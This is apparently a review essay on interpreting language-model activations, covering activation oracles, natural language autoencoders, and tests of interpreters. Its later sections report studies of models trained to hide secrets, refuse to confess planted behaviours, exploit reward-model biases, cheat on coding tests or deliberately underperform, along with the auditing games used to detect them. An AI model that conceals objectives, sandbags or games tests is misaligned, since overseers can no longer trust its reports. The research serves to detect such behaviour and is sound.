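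Some naturally occurring states can be labelled exactly without any intervention. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) trains models to report which of their "experts" (sub-networks that each process only some of the words) handled a particular word. The software running the model can record the correct answer without error. However, training a model to report on itself changes its weights and may change the correct answer, so the paper recommends recomputing the labels throughout training. These labels also don't show what the expert did with the word.

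## Do interpreters trained on easy questions generalise to hard ones?

Labels from tools always include some of the tools' mistakes. Labels are easier to get from the text that a language model reads, which contains the answers to many questions about what the activations should hold. If a conversation opens with an instruction to talk like a pirate, the model's activations a few sentences later probably hold something about pirates. The label for "How will the assistant talk?" is "like a pirate". Researchers can produce hundreds of thousands of such questions, show the interpreter the activations but not the text, and train it to give the answers.

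Anyone can answer these questions by reading the text, so nobody needs an interpreter for them. Researchers hope that an interpreter trained on them will learn to read activations in general, so that it can also answer questions the text doesn't settle, such as whether a model is hiding something. Unlike the decompilers, these interpreters are at least trained on real language models. So far, they answer some hard questions that simpler tools can't, but they are often wrong, and several of their successes may come from inferring the text.

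### Questions written from the prompt

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, proposed this kind of training for open-ended questions. It works as follows:

1. Put an instruction, such as the one about pirates, in front of an ordinary user message.
2. Have a GPT model write questions and answers about the instruction.
3. Run the subject model on the whole prompt and record its activations at the user's message.
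4. Insert these activations into a copy of the subject model, and fine-tune the copy to answer the questions.

Step 3 is what makes the task more than copying. The user's message doesn't mention pirates, so the interpreter has to find the mark that the instruction left on the way the model processed other words. (The training data also include easier cases, with activations from the instruction itself.)

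The abstract of *LatentQA* fairly calls the data "pseudo-labeled", because the answers come from the prompt and nobody checks whether the activations contain them. In one training example, a user asks for a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. The labelled answer to a question about how the assistant engages the user is that it presents such paradoxes, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". The claim about paradoxes follows from the text, but the quoted phrase is padding that no one could confirm from the activations.

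*Building Better Activation Oracles* argues that many of the answers can't easily be found in the activations. In that case the interpreter gets the lowest loss by giving whatever answer is most likely for the question, so training teaches it to guess.

The original interpreter is also hard to check. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failure to reproduce it from the released code and weights. Most of the evidence therefore comes from interpreters that other groups trained on the same questions.

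### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues trained their activation oracles on a wider mixture of tasks, because they wanted one interpreter for any question. The user's prompt to the oracle gives the layer the activations came from, a row of question marks as placeholders, and the question, for example "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each placeholder receives one activation from the subject model. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder after its second layer, and v is the activation to be explained, the oracle continues with

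h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h = (3, 4) and v = (0, 20), then ‖h‖ = 5 and h′ = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from any layer without adjustment. It also discards the length of v, since (0, 40) would give the same result, so the oracle can't answer questions that depend on how strong an activation is.

The training data combine three kinds of task:

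| Task | Example question | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What is the assistant's tone? | the prompt, as in *LatentQA* |
| Classification | Is this statement true? | seven existing labelled datasets |
| Context prediction | Can you predict the previous 12 tokens that came before this? | the text itself |

In context prediction, the oracle receives the activations for 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this requires no labelling, so any collection of text can supply more examples. Context prediction accounts for about 600,000 of the roughly one million training examples. Training also takes little compute. An oracle for Qwen3-8B took 10 hours on one graphics processor, about as long as Gupta and colleagues needed for a few of the tiny networks in *InterpBench*.

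### From familiar models to models with secrets

The smallest step beyond an oracle's training is a new question about the same subject model. The oracles clearly beat the untrained models, which scored close to chance, on seven classification datasets that were not in the training data, including ones on news topics and languages. However, the answers to these questions were all still contained in the text.

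A larger change is to question a subject model that was fine-tuned after the oracle was trained. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows instructions without revealing them. The instructions are written in base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. The oracle identified 59% of the hidden instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method with access to the model's internals. Because the prompt contains the encoded instruction, an oracle could in principle succeed by recovering the string and decoding it.

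The hardest change is to ask for something that the input doesn't contain in any form. The 20 word-guessing models, one of which hides the word "tree", test this. All are versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B, and each learned its word from hints in training data that never mention it. The oracle named the right word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. This oracle and the one for hidden instructions had trained only on the original model's activations. The models' makers had also mixed in 90% ordinary chat data, which should weaken the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves.

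On one of the three secret-keeping tasks (the third was to find out which gender a model assumes its user has), a method that needs no access to the model's internals beat the oracle. One method of this kind starts the user's message with "The secret is" and lets the model finish it. But the oracle needed only one question per task, chosen from two that the researchers had written, while the earlier methods used pipelines tuned by hand for each task.

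Karvonen and colleagues also gave the oracle a new type of input, the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The six fine-tuned models gave dangerous advice on money, sport or medicine. An automated investigator that used the oracle's descriptions scored 2 out of 5 on average, the score for identifying the subject of the bad advice. This matched the score for Minder and colleagues' method for activation differences, which has to be tuned for each task. Neither method led the investigator to report that something was wrong with the models in general. However, half of the models' training data was ordinary chat, and most of them did behave normally outside the one subject.

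### More examples or more kinds of examples?

Adding datasets to the mixture almost always helped. Karvonen and colleagues compared four stages of training on twelve combinations of model and test, and the full mixture was best in ten. But each added dataset also meant more examples, so they ran a separate comparison on Qwen3-8B to tell the two effects apart:

| Training data | Examples | Result |
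|---|---|---|
| Instructions and classification | 400,000 | worst on most tests |
| All three tasks | 400,000 | better on most tests |
| All three tasks | 1,000,000 | best overall |

In the second row, context prediction replaced more than half of the labelled questions, and the oracle still improved. Variety therefore matters as well as quantity, as Shenoy and colleagues also found for planted behaviours. The result is encouraging given the shortage of labels, because the examples that helped need no labelling.

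An oracle trained on the *LatentQA* questions alone was still about as good as the best earlier internal methods on all three secret-keeping tasks. It was less dependable, though. With the best learning rate (the size of each training step), it identified the user's gender correctly 91% of the time, but with the second-best only 65%.

None of this training teaches an oracle to output "I don't know", because every example has an answer. Karvonen and colleagues observed that the oracle often gives an answer even when its confidence is low. A user can reduce the problem by asking the same question several times and keeping only answers that mostly agree. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, an oracle got 46.6% of secret words right with one answer each. When the researchers took ten answers and kept only cases in which at least eight agreed, 19.4% of cases remained, and 94.3% of those answers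 were right. Out of 100 words, that gives about 18 right answers and one wrong one, compared with 47 right and 53 wrong from single answers. This method filters out guesses that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that the oracle repeats every time.

### Reading the activations or rebuilding the text?

An interpreter could do well on many of these questions without learning anything about how the subject model works. It could recover the input text from the activations, then answer from the text as any language model would. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, set out this objection, now known as text inversion. (The first author, Millicent Li, is not the Li whose team trained Llama to describe its own features.)

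They began with a set of factual questions that earlier work had used to test interpreters, for example about the currency of a country named in the input. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the *LatentQA* data and gave it activations from another copy of Llama. For comparison, they gave an ordinary Llama the input text and no activations. They also trained a separate model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct text from activations, and let an ordinary Llama answer from the reconstruction. These are the average scores over six kinds of fact:

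| What Llama answered from | Correct |
|---|---|
| Activations, after training on *LatentQA* | 64% |
| The original text | 64% |
| Text reconstructed from the activations | 64% |

The activations therefore contain enough of the text to answer these questions, and access to them gave no advantage over reading the text. A good score on such a test can't show that the interpreter does more than reconstruct the text internally, though this result doesn't prove that it does so.

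Li and colleagues then built a test that an interpreter can't solve by reading alone. *PersonaQA* consists of invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They fine-tuned the subject model on biographies and interviews until it had learned the facts, then had the interpreter answer questions about a person from the subject model's activations. In the first version, the attributes fitted the name, so someone with a Brazilian-sounding name was likely to come from Brazil. In the second, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in the third, they made up the names and attributes entirely.

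| Version of *PersonaQA* | Ordinary Llama, text only | Interpreter with activations |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | 15.2% | 32.7% |
| Attributes shuffled | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Everything made up | 0% | 0% |

The interpreter appeared accurate only when it could guess the attributes from the name. When it was given activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers matched the original, stereotypical attributes better than the shuffled ones.

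The most damaging experiment reversed the roles, so that the interpreter had trained on the made-up people's biographies and the subject model, an ordinary Llama, had never encountered them. The subject's activations contained nothing about these people, so a faithful interpreter should have scored zero. The trained interpreter gave the answers from the biographies 27% of the time on average, slightly more often than in a similar experiment where the subject model did know the people (24%). Each question had at most ten possible answers, so part of both scores is luck, but the interpreter was evidently drawing on its own memory.

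### The oracle authors' reply

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on their own version of *PersonaQA*, because the original data were not public. They fine-tuned subject models on 500 biographies and interviews for each of 100 invented people with shuffled attributes. The subject model received only "My name is" and a name, and the oracle had to give the person's favourite food or another attribute. They had trained the oracle on the original model, so it could not have learned about these people in training.

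For the open models, accuracy rose from about 5% with an untrained oracle to about 14% with the full training mixture. Repeating a common answer would not usually reach 14%, since a given answer often applied to only three to five of the 100 people. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but versions trained on less varied data did about equally well, so the wider mixture does not explain that score. On an easier version of the test with two options per question, trained oracles clearly beat untrained ones on all four models.

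This is good evidence that the oracles read information that was in neither the text nor their own memory, though only a small amount. The subject models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the information may not be robustly present in the activations, since the same models fell to near chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts. In the experiment where Li and colleagues could train a linear probe, it got only about 25% right. If a model retrieves a person's favourite food only when the question comes up, even a perfect interpreter would find little about it in the activations at the person's name.

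### Tests with identical text

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the words the same and change the context they appear in. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) did this with the released oracles for Qwen3 models in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. From the model's reasoning, they collected 54 neutral phrases that could appear in either case, like "That means we only need to". The oracle had to tell from the activations at such a phrase whether information was missing.

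The oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete versions of a problem in 53 of 54 cases. It also reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never identified the missing fact. These results count against the oracle only if the activations at the few words it read contained the answer, and they may not have.

In another experiment, the researchers studied points where the model abandons a line of reasoning, often with the word "Wait". About 10% of the oracle's explanations were correct and specific. Roughly half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the reasoning in 15 cases to contain a different mistake, keeping the words at the probed position unchanged. The oracle sometimes changed its explanation correctly, but when it did, it always repeated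 a keyword from just before that position. For example, its explanation switched from algebraic identities to checking digits when "units digit" appeared immediately before the position.

One would expect this from the training data, since most examples reward the oracle for reproducing nearby words. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the work, identifies the oracle's own knowledge as another confound. When Jakkli and colleagues asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Fine-tuning it to answer questions had apparently loosened its censorship, so its answers about hidden knowledge may not have come from the subject model.

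The oracles did better in a few tests. In one, Jakkli and colleagues pushed the subject model's activations towards "pirate". The oracle detected this even when the push was so weak that the output text barely changed and a language model reading the text noticed no difference. The oracle also correctly answered 66% of multiple-choice questions about changes in reasoning, against 47% for a language model that saw only the same words, but there were only 15 questions, so the gap is three answers.

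### Harder questions for training

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, by Karvonen, Nanda and others, disputes part of this verdict. It found that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a task of detecting sycophancy (answers bent to please the user), the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. Yet when one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic case were picked at random, it gave "Yes" a higher probability in the sycophantic case 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83, where guessing gives 0.5). The oracle therefore had information about sycophancy, but its threshold for answering "Yes" was too high.

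That can't fully explain the poor results, because Jakkli and colleagues also used AUC for sycophancy and got just 0.60. But they used a larger model and only 20 examples, so the two figures are hard to compare.

The number of activations also matters. When the oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its reasoning, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. The second score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen3-8B that could read the full text, which is some evidence against pure text inversion. Still, a score of 2.10 out of 5 is too low for the oracle's explanations to be reliable.

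The paper's main remedy is to choose questions that can't be answered from the visible text. A language model splits a passage of the subject model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The oracle receives activations from the first part only. The label still comes from text, but from text the subject model had not yet written, so the oracle has to find signs of what that model will do next. Replacing the *LatentQA* questions with these raised the score on a collection of tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change. With activations from five layers and other improvements, the score reached 0.435.

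The researchers call the gains in capability marginal and say the oracle is mainly more pleasant to use, because its answers are more specific and contain fewer made-up details. Additional training on narrow tasks did not make it outperform simple linear probes. Good easy questions may therefore be scarce, even though text is plentiful. A good question must be answerable from the activations but not from text the oracle could reconstruct, and it must be easy to label. Checking that the activations contain the answer is hard without an interpreter that already works.

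Starting from a copy of the subject model helped a lot with feature descriptions, but it can also make an interpreter worse. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) revisits the word-guessing game with oracles built from the secret-keeping models themselves. According to an online summary of the study, such an oracle very rarely recovers its own model's word. Presumably it inherits the training not to say that word. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this by building their oracle from the original model, but an auditor may not have a version from before the model learned the secret.

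### Lies and other model families

Detecting lies would be a natural use for such interpreters, because an auditor can't trust the answers of a model that may be lying. In *Meta-Models*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether an interpreter could learn to do this from training on unrelated questions. They trained phi-2, a small Microsoft model, to answer yes-or-no questions about sentiment, emotions and languages from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They then asked it whether Llama was lying.

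| Training data | Accuracy on lying |
|---|---|
| None | about 20% |
| Sentiment | 75% |
| Sentiment, emotions and language | about 50% |
| All four datasets | about 65% |

Half the correct answers were "yes", so random guessing would score 50%. The untrained model did worse, perhaps because it often failed to give a usable answer. Training on film reviews improved the interpreter's answers about lies, but adding data on emotions and languages removed the gain. The fourth dataset, product reviews in six languages labelled by sentiment, helped more consistently, including when the researchers repeated the experiment with another model, InternLM2.5. Varied training data therefore helped less reliably here than it did for the activation oracles, but each figure is an average of only two runs.

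Text inversion could account for the successes. Llama's prompt contained the correct answer to each question, and Costarelli and colleagues used examples in the prompt to produce the behaviour they wanted. An interpreter that recovered enough of the prompt could compare Llama's statement with the truth. A language model that read the same prompt would have been a useful comparison. Costarelli and colleagues also conclude that their interpreter generalises better than probes, but they present no results for probes.

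More surprising is that phi-2 could read Llama's activations at all, since a different company had trained it on different data. Li and colleagues had much less luck with this. They trained Ministral, a model from the French company Mistral, on the *LatentQA* questions with activations from Llama, then asked it for facts:

| Fact to recover from Llama's activations | Llama as interpreter | Ministral as interpreter |
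|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 79% | 0% |
| Country a food comes from | 45% | 8% |
| Sport an athlete plays | 84% | 20% |
| Company that makes a product | 67% | 5% |

The difference in tasks probably explains most of the contrast, because choosing between yes and no takes far less information than naming a currency. In both studies, the interpreter had also trained on activations from the subject model it was tested on, so neither shows that an interpreter trained on one family of models can interpret another without new training.

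### Training without labels

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consider labels the central weakness of all these methods, because researchers can get them only for a narrow range of cases. Their team at Anthropic therefore developed natural language autoencoders, in which the activation itself takes the label's place. Training adjusts the verbaliser V and the reconstructor R to minimise the

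average of ‖h − R(z)‖², where z is V's description of the activation h.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error of always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7.

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer that h comes from. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, with h as the target. The verbaliser needs reinforcement learning because its output is separate words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

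The method still uses something like labels at the start. An untrained verbaliser produces nonsense, and in early experiments some runs ended in garbled text even as the reconstruction improved. So the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list what a language model would probably attend to when predicting the next words. They first trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the corresponding activations. This brought the fraction of variance explained to between 0.3 and 0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the lists introduce unknown biases, and the finished verbaliser still writes in the style of the lists.

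It also takes much more computing time to train than an oracle. For a Gemma model with 27 billion weights, the reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors, or 576 processor-hours. Training an activation oracle for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B took 90 processor-hours on a somewhat newer type of processor.

### What the verbalisers found

The verbaliser's main advantage is that researchers don't have to think of the right question. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The verbaliser's output mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and even before the user mentioned vodka. This led the researchers to a batch of faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. An oracle asked "Does the model take the user for a Russian speaker?"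 might also have answered "yes", but that could have been a guess prompted by the question.

The researchers tested one explanation by changing the model's activations. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the verbaliser's explanation at the end of that line already included the word "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation, and changed details to match, such as carrots to cheese. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or a rhyme for it about half the time. The word "rabbit" in the explanation therefore corresponded to something the model used, although the explanation also quoted lines that were not in the prompt.

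They also ran an auditing contest on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed biases of reward models, for instance by adding chocolate to recipes. An automated investigator won if it found the common reason behind these habits. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the investigator won 12% to 15% of the time with the verbaliser and less than 3% with other tools, in both cases without seeing the training data. Shenoy and colleagues' interpreter, which was trained on labels, unlike the verbaliser, had never reported the reason for such habits in a similar model. But the verbaliser hardly helped the investigator find more of the individual habits, and a verbaliser trained on a later layer did not reveal the reason.

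### Are label-free explanations faithful?

Training without labels removes the risk of learning wrong ones, but the explanations still contain false claims about the input text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about specific details. For a text on Korean history, the verbaliser named a royal chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be true, so users can use recurrence as a rough filter.

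The training objective may explain why such errors persist. The researchers deleted single claims from explanations and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it most on average, but deleting a false claim related to the text worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. The name of the wrong chronicle still indicates that the text is about Korean history, so training can reward a false detail for the true theme it conveys.

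Chen and her co-authors limited such details, while keeping the gains in usefulness, by changing what the explanation has to predict. Many different situations can share one average activation, and an explanation gets no credit for telling them apart when the reconstructor has to output a single activation. Suppose an activation is a single number. In one situation it is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and in another it is spread evenly between −√3 and √3. The average is 0 and the expected squared error of guessing 0 is 1 in both situations, so the original reward is the same for both. Scoring the explanation on the whole distribution can reward it for telling the two situations apart.

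Text inversion is less of a threat than it is for oracles, because the explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the input texts are longer, so the verbaliser sometimes quotes its input but can't copy all of it. The verbaliser's own knowledge is still a problem. In the auditing contest, it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already held what that model had learned about reward-model biases. When an explanation mentioned the invented Oxford study that had taught the model these biases, the name could have come from the verbaliser's memory instead of the activation, much as in the *PersonaQA* experiments. The investigator benefited either way, but the contest is weaker evidence that the verbaliser reads activations than the win rate suggests.

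An explanation may correctly describe what an activation contains but still be wrong about its purpose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that rebuilding the activation tests whether the explanation picks out the right activation, but not whether its claims about how the model uses that activation are true. The experiment with the mouse was necessary to test those claims.

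Bazzani and Mossing report that letting the verbaliser use activations from several layers and positions improved its results on auditing tests, such as detecting whether a hint had misled a model. They also found ways to reduce false claims.

Label-free training has not made labelled questions unnecessary either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned verbalisers on the *LatentQA* data so that users could ask them specific questions. These verbalisers did better than an oracle trained on the questions alone, but more reinforcement learning before fine-tuning did not reliably help. Models that had first learned to reproduce the preceding text from an activation were often just as good and took less compute to train. But when they had trained on two or three million examples of that simpler task, in one of the tests they wrote out the preceding text instead of answering the question.

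## How can an interpreter be checked on a model nobody has interpreted?

The simplest test of an interpreter compares its answers with labels that it did not see in training. This works for networks that someone can already explain, such as compiled ones. For an ordinary language model, researchers have nothing to compare the answers with, so the shortage of labels hampers testing as well as training. They can still check whether an explanation's consequences come true, or test the interpreter on cases where they know the answer. A pass means something different in each test:

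| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Predict activations or outputs on new inputs | the explanation fits those inputs | whether the model uses what the explanation describes |
| Change the named part and predict the effect | the part has this effect in this task | other tasks, and the rest of the mechanism |
| Describe functions with known descriptions | the interpreter can work out functions of this kind | whether parts of real networks resemble them |
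| Find an objective that researchers planted | investigators can find objectives planted this way | objectives that arose in ordinary training |

### Predicting when a neuron is active

In the best-known prediction test, from 2023, Bills and others at OpenAI had GPT-4 explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model. As Atkinson and Feucht recount, GPT-4 wrote each explanation from passages in which the neuron was very active. A second copy of GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation alone, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Li and colleagues later used the same kind of score to test feature descriptions.

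OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that the vast majority of its explanations scored poorly. About 1,700 of the 307,200 neurons had a score of at least 0.8. Scores also fell sharply with larger subject models.

Even the best explanations did badly in a stricter test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of them by writing sentences containing words that fit each explanation and by searching a large collection of text for words that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the words that fit, and only 50% of the words that activated them fit the explanation.

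The original score missed these errors because it usually depended on ten passages, the five with the highest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the explanation says "2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The wrong explanation would therefore nearly always score as well as the right one. To find the mistake, a tester has to look for passages that contain "2001".

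This requires knowing which words an explanation covers, and explanations in English are often too vague for that. For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta. More than 30% of the GPT-4 explanations contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, which is an argument for decompilers. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) points out that researchers also have not settled on one way of scoring explanations.

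### High scores without reading the explanation

Some prediction tests are so easy that the explanation hardly matters. In a cheaper test called fuzzing, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the marked tokens fit. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined 1,001 stored runs of this test for sparse autoencoder features on Neuronpedia. (This is Xupeng Chen, not the Chen who studied made-up details in activation explanations.)

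The software had cut the passages for active features to 17 tokens, nearly always with the strongest activation on the ninth, or middle, token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked therefore scored 0.979, compared with 0.5 for guessing and 0.838 for the language models that read the explanations. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia does not store them, but the rule still scored 0.880 under a less favourable assumption about their positions.

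The language models had probably not exploited this flaw, since they rarely agreed with the rule in the few cases where it was wrong. But if a rule that ignores the explanation can get a near-perfect score, a good score is weak evidence for the explanation. Chen recommends publishing the score of the best such rule alongside each result, and repeating the test with explanations shuffled among features. On passages cut at random places, one model's predictions correlated at 0.331 with the real activations when it read the right explanations and at 0.013 when it read shuffled ones, so a carefully built prediction test can work.

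In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) created a different control by replacing the weights of language models with random numbers. They then trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations and had another model explain the features. For the larger models, these explanations scored about as well as explanations of features from the trained originals.

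The explanations of the random networks may be correct. A random network still passes on information about its input, so a feature may respond to a single word, which is easy to describe. In the trained models, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider variety of words in later layers. An interpreter could therefore get a high average score by describing simple features well, without explaining anything the network had learned.

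### Changing the part that the explanation names

An explanation, like a feature label, may predict a neuron's activations well without describing what those activations do. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help to count sentences. Intervening on the neuron can distinguish between these two functions.

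Huang and colleagues check explanations with activation patching. Suppose that, according to an explanation, a certain neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is", which the model completes with "2024". The test replaces that neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". The model should then answer "2001", and if it still answers "2024", the explanation has failed.

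They found no single neuron that could change an answer this way, so they swapped groups of neurons with similar explanations. On most tasks, choosing the neurons by GPT-4's explanations worked no better than choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words worked much better. This is a serious failure of the explanations, but part of the problem may be that each one describes a single neuron. If a model spreads its representation of the year over hundreds of neurons, even an accurate description of one of them would fail this test.

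Bills and his co-authors had proposed an intervention test themselves. They replaced the neuron's activations with those predicted from the explanation, and compared the effect with that of replacing them with the neuron's average:

score = 1 − (change in output with predicted activations) / (change in output with average activation).

If the predicted activations change the model's output by 0.02 and the average changes it by 0.08, the score is 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. They mostly used correlation instead because it took less compute and seemed a reasonable substitute.

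Passing an intervention test is stronger evidence than passing a prediction test, but it covers only the named part and the chosen task. An explanation of a whole mechanism would have to pass a test for every step, as the explanations of the networks in *InterpBench* do. Even then, a different explanation might pass all the same tests, because a network can have more than one explanation.

### Functions with known descriptions

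Researchers can instead test the interpreter itself on problems with known answers. Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023), in *FIND*, wrote more than 2,000 functions meant to resemble parts of trained networks. Some transform numbers or strings of letters, some detect a concept such as road transport, and others map countries to their capitals. Many have complications, such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia. The interpreter chooses inputs, observes the outputs and then has to describe the function, in some cases with code. These are the success rates for GPT-4:

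| Kind of function | Form of answer | No examples given | Examples given first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | code | 33% | – |
| Strings | code | 23% | – |
| Strings | description | 82% | – |
| Concept detectors | description | 56% | 89% |
| Factual relations | description | 78% | 92% |

The best system failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. According to Rott Shaham in MIT CSAIL's *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, such systems often missed irregular behaviour in part of a function's range, probably because they tried too few inputs there. GPT-4 is long out of date, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models could do.

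The two rows for strings show how much the results depend on the scoring. For code, the outputs had to match exactly. For descriptions, a language model had to pick which of three input-output pairs fit the description, so a vague description could pass, and guessing would succeed a third of the time. A description of a relation can also score well if it misses an exception, because only two of the ten test questions covered the exception. For example, "gives the capital of a country" could still get eight right.

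*FIND* tests only part of what an interpreter needs to do, because it hides the inside of each function. An interpreter can pass by observing behaviour alone, even if it can't read weights or activations.

### Searching for a planted objective

An auditing game tests something closer to practical use. One team trains a model to have a hidden objective, and other teams try to discover it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model trained to exploit biases in reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same kind of objective in their contest. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in the 2025 game found the objective. Sparse autoencoders were among the tools that helped them.

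Auditing games with human investigators are realistic, but they give few data points. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a contest to detect models that deliberately underperform, had ten models and one team of investigators. The team could not repeat the game after learning the answers, so the organisers could not estimate how often its methods would succeed. They also warn that a method that works once people know which models deliberately underperform might not have worked during the contest.

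*AuditBench* makes the game repeatable by using a language model as the investigator. Shenoy and colleagues tested their interpreter on this benchmark of 56 models. The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then trained the models not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times with each tool and had ten guesses each time.

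| What the investigator could use | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many text openings for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many messages that the model writes in the user's role | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose first words are fixed | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Five tools that did use the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and with the weaker method to keep them from confessing. With the stronger method, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Averaged over all tools, investigators succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, so a benchmark built from only one type could be very misleading.

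An auditing game also tests the investigator as much as the tool, so a failed audit doesn't show that the tool's output was wrong. In one case, an investigator audited a model that cheats on coding tests. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to programming contests, which were directly relevant, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

An audit may also succeed without any help from the tool. *Pando* (2026) isolates the tool's contribution by planting behaviours in models that explain themselves truthfully, falsely or not at all. When the explanations were truthful, prompting worked at least as well as any method that used the internals. A fair test of an interpreter therefore needs models that don't reveal the answer when prompted.

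### From planted objectives to natural ones

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt how far success in these games would carry over to objectives that arose in ordinary training. They planted each of three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in small language models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that different versions of a model showed their quirk about equally often, but the success of activation oracles and other tools still varied greatly between versions.

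In the most realistic method, researchers built the quirk into the data from a stage of the model's original training instead of adding a separate round of fine-tuning. These models were often among the hardest to interpret, though models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally even harder. The models had only about a billion weights, but the result suggests that an interpreter's score depends partly on how researchers planted the quirk.

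Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used behaviour that models already had instead of planting any. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts and uses a language model to find unexpected behaviour. It then edits the prompt to find the cause. For example, one prompt asked Google's Gemma 3 about a short function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3's answer was that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the function returns 2 to 11. It made this mistake in only 1 of 30 responses when the parameters had the neutral names a and b.

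Each experiment provides a question with a known answer, such as "Would renaming the parameters change the mistake?" The answer is "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if the change was at most 15 points. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted the answers from the conversation, alone or with help from an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions, even after another model spent a night optimising how to use them.

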